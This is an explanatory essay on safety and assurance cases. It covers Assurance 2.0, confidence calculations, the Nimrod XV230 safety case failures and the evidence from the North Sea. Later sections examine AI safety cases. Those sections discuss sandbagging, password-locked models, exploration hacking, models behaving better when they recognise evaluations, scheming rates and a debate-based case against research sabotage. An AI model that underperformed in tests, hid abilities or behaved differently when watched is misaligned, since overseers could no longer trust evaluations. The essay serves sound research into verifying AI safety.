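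BlackBerry QNX makes software for cars and medical devices. Its safety cases satisfied outside auditors from 2010 to 2016, but for a 2018 product it redid its argument using eliminative induction. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes the company's view that this threw a "harsh, cold light" on the argument. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a case can pass an audit before anyone has seriously tried to doubt it.

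Eliminative argumentation turns the whole case into a negative argument, in which people try to refute every reason why the top claim could be false. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer a positive argument that explains why the claim is true, and use defeaters to test it. They accept that people who write or review a positive argument are prone to confirmation bias, and think that vigorous, sceptical debate is the best defence. Their method records in the case which doubts people raised and how they answered them, so an engineer who redesigns the pump's memory in five years can find the nurse's objection.

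### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that allows only a few kinds of step, which they call blocks. Each step should be deductively valid unless an inductive step is unavoidable. A step can have a "sideclaim", which states the conditions under which the reasoning works.

In the pump case, the sideclaim to the main step would be that the listed ways of getting too much morphine are the only ones. If the sideclaim and all the smaller claims are true, the top claim must be true. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding a premise, but here the added premise has its own place in the diagram and needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that sideclaims could be ordinary premises. They keep sideclaims separate because the conditions on a step are often the main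 source of remaining doubt.

Evidence also enters the argument in two steps. The manufacturer first states what it measured, that the pump recovered its count after all 300 power cuts. It then interprets this to mean that the pump will keep its count when the power fails on a ward. The second step needs a reason, and its sideclaim might be that the power cuts in the laboratory were like those on wards. A reviewer who knows that hospital generators cause brief dips in voltage as well as complete cuts can see exactly where to object.

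Bloomfield and Rushby also want the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. Reviewers must therefore rebut every defeater, or show that any doubt they leave open poses a negligible risk. Many small doubts can add up to a large one, so ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be. Bloomfield and Rushby call an argument "sound" when reviewers have judged that its evidence and reasoning meet this standard, which doesn't guarantee that its premises are true.

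Nobody can confirm that a case is indefeasible in the full sense, because that would require knowing what people might discover later. Reviewers can confirm only that no known doubt overturns any premise, and that people with the right knowledge looked hard for doubts. Before someone mentioned the double-strength bag, the pump's designers might sincerely have thought that their first three claims were enough. Hospitals have used pumps for decades and seen many of the ways they fail, so a thorough search is more reassuring for a pump than for a new kind of machine.

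### Ten premises at 95%

Even a reviewer who accepts every premise won't be certain of them all. Suppose the finished pump case has ten premises, the top claim is true only if all ten are true, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. How sure should the reviewer be of the top claim?

If each of the ten premises is false in five of 100 cases like this one, and the premises are independent, all ten will be true in about 60 cases, because 0.95^10 is about 0.60. If no two premises are false in the same case, all ten will be true in only 50 cases. If the premises are all false in the same five cases, all ten will be true in the other 95. So if the reviewer doesn't know how the premises depend on each other, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

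The probability that all the premises are true is higher when they share a weakness than when each could fail separately. For example, if one laboratory did four of the tests with the same meter, a faulty meter could make all four premises false together, but the case would not face four separate chances of failure. When two pieces of evidence support a single claim, however, a shared weakness makes the second piece worth less.

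To be 95% sure of the top claim with ten independent premises, the reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend calculations like these, but they now rarely do, because the figure for the top claim always comes out very low in a large case, and takes little notice of how the argument works. They work out the confidence that three smaller claims give to a larger one, when the reviewer is 90%, 85% and 80% sure of them:

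| How the three claims work together | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Each covers an equal and separate share of the doubts | average of the three | 0.85 |
| The strongest one covers everything the others do | highest of the three | 0.90 |
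| Each independently removes some of the same doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

The same three numbers can therefore mean a 45% chance of being wrong or a 0.3% chance. The reviewer can't choose between the rows without knowing why the claims are in the argument, which a bare list doesn't show. The average would be right for a single hour on the ward if the pump faced only one of three equally likely conditions in that hour. But a pump that will face all three conditions during its life is safe only if all three claims are true, so the average would overstate the chance that it is safe.

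### Numbers that hide a weak point

Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed many ways to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA, examined twelve of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They changed some details in the proposers' own examples and found that nine of the twelve techniques then gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example and the third had one that wasn't suited to this test.

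Six of the techniques let good evidence about one hazard hide bad evidence about another. One of them scores how far the evidence for each claim is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and got a sufficiency score of 0.801 for the claim that all of them were under control. They then supposed that the evidence about the twentieth hazard was almost worthless, and cut its sufficiency from 0.80 to 0.05. The score for the whole system fell only to 0.765, and the argument was still rated acceptable. A pump with one proven way to overdose a patient could pass in the same way if its designers listed enough other hazards that were well controlled.

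Next, they merged the first nineteen hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. The score fell from 0.765 to 0.079, and the argument became unacceptable. Conversely, a manufacturer could raise its score by dividing a hazard it had dealt with into many small ones.

In another technique, reviewers answer whether information exists about the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long and well-documented history of incompetence. Reviewers would answer yes because that information exists, so the technique could rate the engineers' list as highly trustworthy. A third technique gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the reviewer was 85% sure the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only to 86.4%.

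They also looked for evidence that the techniques work in practice, and found little. One team tested its technique on 31 master's students, but seemed to have used the same data to set up the technique and to judge its accuracy. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its approach would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the burden of proof lies with those who propose a technique, and that nobody should yet rely on one to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They did not claim that the underlying probability theory is wrong, and they did not compare the techniques with unaided human judgement, which might do worse.

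Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the techniques go wrong because they try to judge the logic, the objections and the strength of the evidence all at once. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers check the logic and answer the defeaters before they calculate confidence. They would reject the system with one uncontrolled hazard at that stage, so the hazard could not be lost in an average. When they do calculate confidence in the system, they multiply by their confidence in the sideclaim, so the result would be close to zero if they thought the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby think the example of splitting up hazards is contrived, since dividing one set of tests into ten parts would leave less confidence in each part.

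This answers most of the counterexamples, but by giving the numbers a much smaller role. In a 2024 presentation for NCC Group, which now owns Adelard, Bloomfield says the figures are meant for exploring trade-offs, not for delivering a verdict. For example, they might help the pump's manufacturer decide whether to spend its remaining budget on testing more power cuts or on a trial with nurses. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that words have dangers too. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, people interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. As an example of the danger of numbers, they cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about its seals.

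Bloomfield and Rushby's own method can also give odd results. In one of their examples, tests make a reviewer 95% confident in a claim about some software, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the reviewer is only 90% sure that they are independent enough, the method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gets 89.5%, which is less than the tests gave alone. Even if the analysis only repeated what the tests had covered, the reviewer should still be 95% confident because of the tests, so the overall figure should be about 99%. The 89.5% is a safe lower limit but a misleading estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby also report no trial showing that reviewers who use their method make better decisions, which is the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for.

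### Five questions for any safety document

A reader can use the most valuable parts of these methods without a diagram or a calculation. The five questions below apply equally to a thousand-page safety case and a single page of prose. Good answers don't guarantee that the system is safe, but a bad answer shows where the reader has only the writer's word.

1. Is the claim precise? "The pump is safe" is not. "On a general ward, the pump will not give a patient more morphine in an hour than the doctor prescribed" is, because it names the harm, the limit and the setting.

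2. Is each inference justified? The document should explain why the smaller claims are enough for the larger one, and why a test on a laboratory bench tells us about a ward. A line between two boxes is not an explanation.

3. Are defeaters sought and answered? The reader should find out who looked for objections and what they found, including at least some that were hard to answer. If the only objections are easy ones, either nobody looked very hard or somebody left the others out.

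4. Is it stated what would overturn the conclusion? The manufacturer might write that the case lapses if it changes the software, or if any hospital reports a pump that restarted with its count at zero. It should do this before the pump goes on sale, when it can't yet know which conditions will prove inconvenient.

5. Can a reviewer inspect the evidence? A reviewer who can read the logs of the 300 power cuts, or borrow a pump and pull out its plug, doesn't have to take the manufacturer's word for what happened.

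## Have safety cases in other industries exposed errors or hidden them?

The safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, both exposed and hid errors. It listed the hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft, but the team that prepared it never assessed that hazard properly, and the people who approved it had not read it carefully.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, and all 14 people aboard died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and seeped into a bay containing a duct of very hot air. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out.

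The danger had built up over decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case should have caught the problem. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, began work on the safety case in 2001, and a Ministry of Defence team finished it in 2005, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser.

According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was both. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it gave the misleading impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.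 The ministry's team later classed H73 as tolerable.

A bare claim at a meeting hid the error, but the written case exposed it to the extent that anyone who had read the reports and counted the open hazards would have known the job was unfinished.

Many of those involved in the Nimrod safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of that time and the RAF only began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

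### False premises

The written case also contained plain mistakes, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* goes through as a warning to people who write safety cases. (The government set up the authority after the review to regulate British military flying.) Four of the mistakes concern the hot duct and the fuel near it.

| Premise in the safety case | The real aircraft |
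|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect a fire and put it out | The bay had no such system |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, couplings were leaking about once a fortnight |

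People who worked on the aircraft could have corrected every row, and the last one needed only arithmetic. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year, so if the figure of one in a million was for a whole aircraft, nearly 3,000 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce that many. But Haddon-Cave found that very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew that the safety case existed. Its full contents were available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

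The premises were specific enough to challenge, but the people who could have challenged them never saw them. Although the document looked like an argument, its readers used it as an assurance. In one respect it may even have been worse than a bare claim, because, according to the manual, the imaginary fire-suppression system could have discouraged people from thinking further about fire.

The written steps did help the investigators. If BAE Systems had written only that the aircraft was safe, the investigators could have said this was wrong, but not which beliefs about the duct were wrong or who should have corrected them. Haddon-Cave thinks a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He was judging with hindsight, but H73 was already on the list, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on.

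### Paper safety elsewhere

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Some were long mainly to justify the consultants' invoices or to impress by their bulk. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants had never visited the type of aircraft they wrote about. Auditors tended to check that people had followed the process, not that the contents were right.

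Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had already heard much the same about the railways while investigating the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

The faults also persisted after the Nimrod review. The Military Aviation Authority reports in its manual that people still too often used safety cases to store evidence without connecting it to the claim. The ONR, which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, includes the Nimrod failings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors, presumably because it thinks the nuclear industry could repeat them.

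Inquiries and audits look for failures, so their findings can't show how common paper safety is. When an engineer moves a pipe because of a safety case and this prevents a fire, nobody holds an inquiry.

### Fallacies in three safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), examined safety cases without waiting for an accident. They found eight that were public and chose three that people outside the field could follow. One was about reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, and another was about managing all European airspace as a single system. The third was about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and included the claim that the clay would be stable enough for at least ten million years. Two of the researchers independently read each argument, noted every step they thought was faulty, and then agreed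 on a final list. For the two airspace cases, they read only the main diagrams.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| European airspace as a single system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste in clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The most common fault was a premise that didn't support its claim. For example, the first case claimed to have direct evidence that the training for flight crews was well designed, but three of its four premises said only that someone had specified parts of the training. The second case argued that the whole of European airspace would be safe because each region would be. It overlooked the new mistakes that could happen when aircraft pass from one region's controllers to another's.

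Only eight of the 45 faults on the final lists had been noticed by both reviewers. One mistake kept recurring in the first case, and Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. But even if we count that mistake once, the overlap is only five of 31 faults, or about one in six. Each reviewer also found two examples of misleading language in the first case, and none of them matched.

We can use the overlap to estimate how many faults neither reviewer noticed. In the second case, B noticed four of A's ten faults. If B notices 40% of all faults, the eight that B found suggest a total of about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so they would have missed about six. The true total would be higher if some faults are harder for everyone to see, and lower if some of the 14 weren't really faults, which is possible when two readers disagree this much. Greenwell and his colleagues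 were not trying to measure agreement, and one of their reviewers knew more logic than the other. Still, a single reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a safety case gives us less reassurance than we might hope.

The researchers did not assess whether the systems were safe, and two of the three cases were preliminary. They then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for. They left out wishful thinking, because nobody is likely to write it into a safety case, and they assumed that people who write safety cases don't set out to deceive. The list would therefore have been of limited use with the Nimrod. If the bay has a system that puts out fires, it is reasonable to infer that a fire there is less dangerous, but somebody needed to look in the bay to check that it had one.

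### Does arguing for safety make people miss danger?

Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task of showing that a system is safe biases the people who do it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that they will look for evidence of safety and interpret unclear evidence as favorable. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. People make a similar mistake in Wason's card puzzle when they don't turn over the 7, which could disprove the rule. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

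Haddon-Cave similarly called many safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their authors argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He also warned that a diagram with safety as its top goal can tempt people to fit the argument to that conclusion.

The Nimrod example only partly supports Leveson, however. The people involved already thought the aircraft was safe before anyone began the safety case, because it had flown for 30 years. They also did much of what she recommends by listing hazards and trying to classify each one. Asking what could go wrong didn't help them, because they didn't take the question seriously.

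Tim Kelly, the main developer of Goal Structuring Notation, accepted many of the criticisms in his article *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), but blamed the way people write and use safety cases. One trap he described is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after finishing the design. If they find a serious problem at that stage, redesigning the system may cost too much, so they look for reasons why the problem doesn't matter. Kelly's answer is to start the safety case while the design can still change. That was impossible for the Nimrod, whose safety case came more than 30 years after the aircraft entered service.

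Kelly also thought that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge it, and that industries often neglect that skill. In the Military Aviation Authority's summary of his view, regulators aren't opponents, but a weak case is exposed only if somebody questions its claims and assumptions. (Methods for seeking defeaters try to make such questioning part of writing the case.) The Nimrod safety case formally had this protection, but the independent adviser didn't read the reports, and each organisation's approval made it easier for the others to assume that someone had checked.

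Another proposal was to change what people argue for. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. These cases would be short and easy to understand, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would help to write them. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid thought that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should say where more work was needed. After reviewing safety cases in six British industries, Sujan and colleagues (2016) suggested that hospitals might do best to use them to set out risks, not to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable.

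The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations in December 2009. His proposed new name for safety cases was one of the four it rejected, according to 2014 slides from the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). It adopted part of the idea, since the report of the MAA External Audit Panel records that "risk to life" became the new authority's core tenet. But the authority still defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe.

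Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggested that reviewers of AI systems read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the ministry had reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the original purpose. But the slides list only the name as rejected, which is not evidence that anyone tried writing risk cases and found that they didn't work. A second document might well help if the people writing it had good reasons to find problems, but the Nimrod team would probably have left H73 open in a risk case too.

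### The North Sea after Piper Alpha

The offshore industry provides the best-known evidence in favour of safety cases. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, says that major accidents kept happening in the North Sea but stopped after safety cases were introduced. He thinks operators can fit a safety case to their own circumstances, whereas a rule that looks sensible can backfire. He gives the example of a regulation on fire-fighting water that was counter-productive because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have been much more effective.

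The record is encouraging, but major accidents are so rare that a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Excluding helicopter crashes, two accidents on offshore installations in British waters each killed more than ten people between 1965 and 1993: the collapse of the Sea Gem drilling rig in 1965 and the Piper Alpha explosion. There were none in the next 28 years. But if such accidents had kept happening at random at the old rate, there would still have been about a 14% chance of seeing none (e^−2 ≈ 0.14). So even if the new rules were certain to prevent every such accident, a clean record would be only about seven times as likely under them as at the old rate.

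Other changes at about the same time could explain some of the improvement. From 1989, operators had to fit emergency valves to their pipelines, and in 1991 the Health and Safety Executive took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy. Cullen wanted the safety case to be part of a "continuing dialogue" between operator and regulator, so the regulator's questions may have helped as much as the operators' arguments.

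Some serious accidents still happened. Escaping gas killed two men on the Brent Bravo platform in 2003, a helicopter crash killed 16 people in 2009, and a well at the Elgin platform leaked gas for more than seven weeks in 2012. Researchers could learn more by counting gas leaks, which are far more common than disasters, but they would still have to separate the effect of safety cases from that of the other changes.

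### Evidence that safety cases work

Critics find evidence like the North Sea record too thin. Sujan and colleagues cite Leveson and the American law professor Rena Steinzor, who both pointed out in 2011 how little evidence there was that safety cases are effective. In a 2012 report, the Health Foundation, a British charity, listed possible benefits for hospitals, such as making people state what they had left implicit. It also warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise and that the wrong people might write them. These benefits and risks are all plausible, but a hospital can't tell from the lists which to expect.

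NASA funded one of the few attempts to study this question systematically, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill. (An assurance case is like a safety case, but it can also be about other properties, such as security.) Rinehart and his colleagues surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases. For each one, they described how it was supposed to come about and the evidence for and against it, which gives later researchers specific claims to test. But a survey of publications and practitioners' opinions can't show that engineers who use assurance cases build safer systems, especially since practitioners have usually spent years learning the method.

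Habli and colleagues (2020), who work on safety cases themselves, argue in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that researchers need to establish what a safety case is supposed to achieve, and how, before they can choose a way to measure whether it succeeds. A regulator who wants to find design faults needs a different test from a company that wants its engineers to communicate better.

Controlled experiments are scarce, although a small one would not be hard to run. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same drawings, test results and maintenance records for an aircraft with a dangerous fault, and give one group a safety case that declared the aircraft safe. If that group found the fault less often, Leveson's worry would have some experimental support. A third group could write its own safety case from the same records, since people may learn more from writing an argument than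 from reading one. Greenwell and his colleagues planned trials with students and professional engineers, but only to test whether their list of fallacies helped people spot bad arguments.

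## Which premises of AI safety cases are still only asserted?

An engineer could have checked the worst premises in the Nimrod safety case by opening a panel and looking inside, but researchers don't yet know how to check some of the most important premises in AI safety cases. A developer has to leave these as bare claims or find an argument that doesn't need them.

### Four kinds of argument

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. Suppose the worry is that someone will use a model to attack a power grid. In an inability argument, the developer says the model is too bad at hacking to help, even without restrictions. In a control argument, the model might be good enough, but safeguards such as monitoring prevent anyone from using it this way. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could help with the attack but reliably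 refuses. In a deference argument, an AI adviser at least as credible as human experts has judged the model to be safe.

Clymer and his colleagues expected developers to move through four kinds of argument as models became more powerful: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Deference is an odd place to finish, because the argument ends with an AI system's statement that another system is safe. If the advising system gives no reasons, its statement is a bare claim, and the developer has argued only for trusting the adviser. The statement could still be good evidence, as a competent reviewer's verdict can be, but the developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for the adviser.

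The paper also rates sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence the arguments could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

Other researchers have since worked out some of these arguments in detail. In 2024, AISI thought that tests of ability were enough to rule out certain severe risks from the models of the time, and its staff helped to write a template for an inability argument about hacking. A sketch of a control argument and the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument followed in 2025. But in January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues still thought the field lacked a coherent structure that developers could reuse, and they proposed one in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

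### From a cyberattack to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote the hacking template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* to spell out the reasoning that developers already rely on when they cite tests as evidence that a model is safe. The template contains no results for a real model.

The safety case divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a data analyst or engineer who knows little about security and has $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The danger is that, with the model's help, this person could find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

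The developer can't test this ability on a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, which are easier to test and should predict the ability. The proxy tasks here are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player finds a string of characters hidden in a practice system. The model can attempt the puzzles alone or with some human help, or the developer can give the model to volunteers and see how much better they do with it.

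The argument is that if the scores are low enough, the model can't do the puzzles well, so it can't turn the analyst into a more dangerous attacker, and so it poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks. Together with a separate claim about novel attacks, this leads to the conclusion that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The table shows what supports each step. "Evidenced" means only that Goemans and colleagues name the kind of evidence a developer would have to supply.

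| Premise | Status in the template |
|---|---|
| Every cyberattack is either conventional or novel | Assumed |
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Evidenced by monitoring and by plans to revise the case or withdraw the model, but not argued |
| The list of risk models is adequate | Evidenced by outside experts' work |
| The puzzles and pass marks reflect real ability | Argued, and evidenced by experiments and expert opinion |
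| Nothing else about the puzzles matters | Assumed |
| The ways of running the tests cover the risk model | Evidenced by expert opinion |
| The model got low scores | Evidenced by results and independent review |
| The tests drew out the model's full ability | Argued, and evidenced by records of how hard the testers tried and by extra training |
| Nothing else could explain a low score | Assumed |

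Each of the three assumed premises is a claim that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues think the first is true by logic, because conventional and novel attacks are opposites. But they define conventional attacks as those with well-understood techniques that people currently use, and novel attacks as those that rely on speculative AI abilities and unknown methods. An attack that researchers described years ago but nobody has tried fits neither definition. The developer could define a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional, but its evidence about novel attacks would then have to cover attacks like this one too.

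### Did the tests draw out the model's full ability?

According to Goemans and colleagues, a model can score low even if it has the ability being tested. The testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Testers can deal with the first possibility by trying many prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, and training it on examples of solved tasks. Ideally they continue until they know of nothing else that would help much. Goemans and colleagues think less effort is enough when the attacker is unskilled. That seems too lenient, because an unskilled attacker can download software that a skilled one has written. Clymer and colleagues set a better standard by requiring that testers be able to compete with the people who will use the model.

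Goemans and colleagues also recommend setting cautious limits on test scores, to allow for improvements the testers missed. Suppose a professional solves 60% of the puzzles, the developer sets the limit at 30%, and the model solves 20%. If better software doubles the model's score after release, the model will exceed the limit, and if it triples the score, the model will match the professional. The developer can't determine from the test results how large the margin should be.

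Training on solved examples is also their main protection against sandbagging. They cite a study of "password-locked" models, which researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A model that learned to hide an ability by itself might be harder to catch, and Okafor had a similar worry about planted abilities. The solved examples may also suit the model badly if it would have done the task differently. Some governments may have private collections of software flaws that would make better training material than the testers have.

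The developer could instead let the model find its own methods and reward it for success. This doesn't require solved examples, but it works only if the model tries the methods it is good at. A model could avoid those methods so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, admit that they know very little about how serious this problem is or how to prevent it.

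Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. A developer can't reuse that judgement for a later model without new evidence.

### Does a model behave the same way in tests and in use?

An inability argument only has to show what a model can do. A trustworthiness argument also depends on the premise that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well in use. This premise may be false if the model can recognise a test, even when the testers have made no mistakes.

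*Agentic AI governance*, in Solicitors Journal, describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which models behaved less harmfully when they described the scenario as an evaluation than when they took it to be real. Since all the scenarios were simulations, the comparison depends on what the models said about them. A far-fetched scenario, for example, might make a model more likely both to mention a test and to behave well. A model might also suspect a test without saying so. As the article notes, the results aren't evidence that models routinely behave harmfully. But they give reason to doubt that good behaviour in a test implies good behaviour elsewhere, and the developer has the burden of defending that inference.

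A model's ability to notice when it is being tested could have a large effect on a safety case. Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, that a training method could cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A model schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The training may well have worked, but the rate could also be low because the model recognized the tests. Suppose a model schemes in 10% of the cases where it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it notices a test. If it notices nine tests in ten, it will scheme in only 1% of tests, but still in 10% of real cases.

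Rare failures are a problem even if a model never notices it is being tested. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer points out that a fault can be too rare to show up in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, if a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the model each day, about 100 of them will include a dangerous failure. Users may also try harder than the testers to get round the model's rules, so its failure rate could rise after release.

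### Do the tests cover the real threat?

To interpret a score on the puzzles, the developer needs to know how the analyst and the professional would do without the model. The best way to find out is to test people like them, but volunteers in a study may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues say that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data on this. They also warn that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly, and that adding up scores on separate tasks may miss what someone could do by combining them.

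More generally, Lee and colleagues say that developers often have no agreed right answer to compare a model with, so they argue instead that it is no worse than existing people or systems. But those people or systems may never have been certified as safe, so the argument can show that the model adds little risk without showing that the risk is acceptable.

We also can't infer much about risk from a test score until we know where people will use the model. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) discuss a model that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. They argue that the model can't cause this harm on its own, because it also takes a person who wants to do harm and has the necessary resources. The developer therefore needs premises about users and safeguards as well as test results, and the same score could be acceptable in a hospital's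 internal system but not in a free public service.

### Is the list of dangers complete?

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers can avoid testing for every possible attack by testing for those that require the least skill. They reason that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with the others. This works only if attacks that are easy for people are also easy for AI models. A model that is worse than a beginner at some simple tasks could still be better than an expert at a difficult one.

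The template also covers only the risk that the model raises an attacker to a higher level of skill. It leaves out a model that lets an expert carry out ten times as many attacks at the same skill level. Goemans and colleagues list this as a gap, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own, which they considered speculative in 2024. They call dealing with uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

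More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. Lee and colleagues say that some weaknesses, such as models being open to manipulation through role-play, appear only in tests that resemble real use. Feakins and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it is still unclear which hazards a developer should include. They ask whether a system's having learned the wrong goal counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or when a certain number of deaths is foreseeable.

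The claim "We have found every serious danger" is an argument from ignorance unless the developer can show that its search would probably have found any other serious danger. The developer could ask two teams to list the dangers separately and use the overlap to estimate how many both missed, as with the two reviewers' lists of faults in the airspace cases. But even a large overlap wouldn't be very reassuring, because both teams could easily miss a danger nobody has thought of yet.

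### A case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues tried to write a safety case for a system that none of these tests could show to be safe, because it would be slightly better than people at AI research and capable of serious harm. An AI company would use it for its own research, and the main worry is that it would sabotage that research by producing false results. People couldn't always tell whether its answers were right, so they couldn't train it just by rewarding right answers.

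Instead, two AI systems would debate whether an answer was right. A human, or a model that imitates human judgement, would decide who won, and training would reward the winner. If honest arguments usually win, both systems should learn to be honest. Here honesty just means giving correct answers. The safety case makes four main claims:

> 1. Training has made the system good at debating.
> 2. A system that is good at debating gives correct answers nearly all the time.
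> 3. The system will stay that accurate when the company uses it.
> 4. In this setting, a few wrong answers cannot cause unacceptable harm.

To support the first claim, the developer could observe that further training no longer improves the system much. But the system might have stopped improving because it was avoiding arguments that training would have rewarded. Buhl and her colleagues think this is the main thing that could go wrong, but they call that view "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for its evidence blank. They also need evidence that the system isn't avoiding such arguments. They suggest several lines of research but don't yet know how to get this evidence, which they call a major gap.

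The second claim depends on comparing debate with an imaginary process that would consider every possible argument and counterargument, which nobody could run in practice. Buhl and her colleagues hope to prove that debate would reach almost the same answers, and to argue separately that those answers would nearly always be true.

Even this process could go wrong. Some truths may be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project won't work. A false claim may be easy to defend if a word changes meaning partway through the argument. In one part, "reliable" might mean that a system rarely crashes, and in another, that it tells the truth. A judge who saw only one part wouldn't notice. The judges may also share biases that the debaters learn to exploit. A developer could test the judges on mathematics questions with known answers, but they might be worse at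 judging questions about AI research.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

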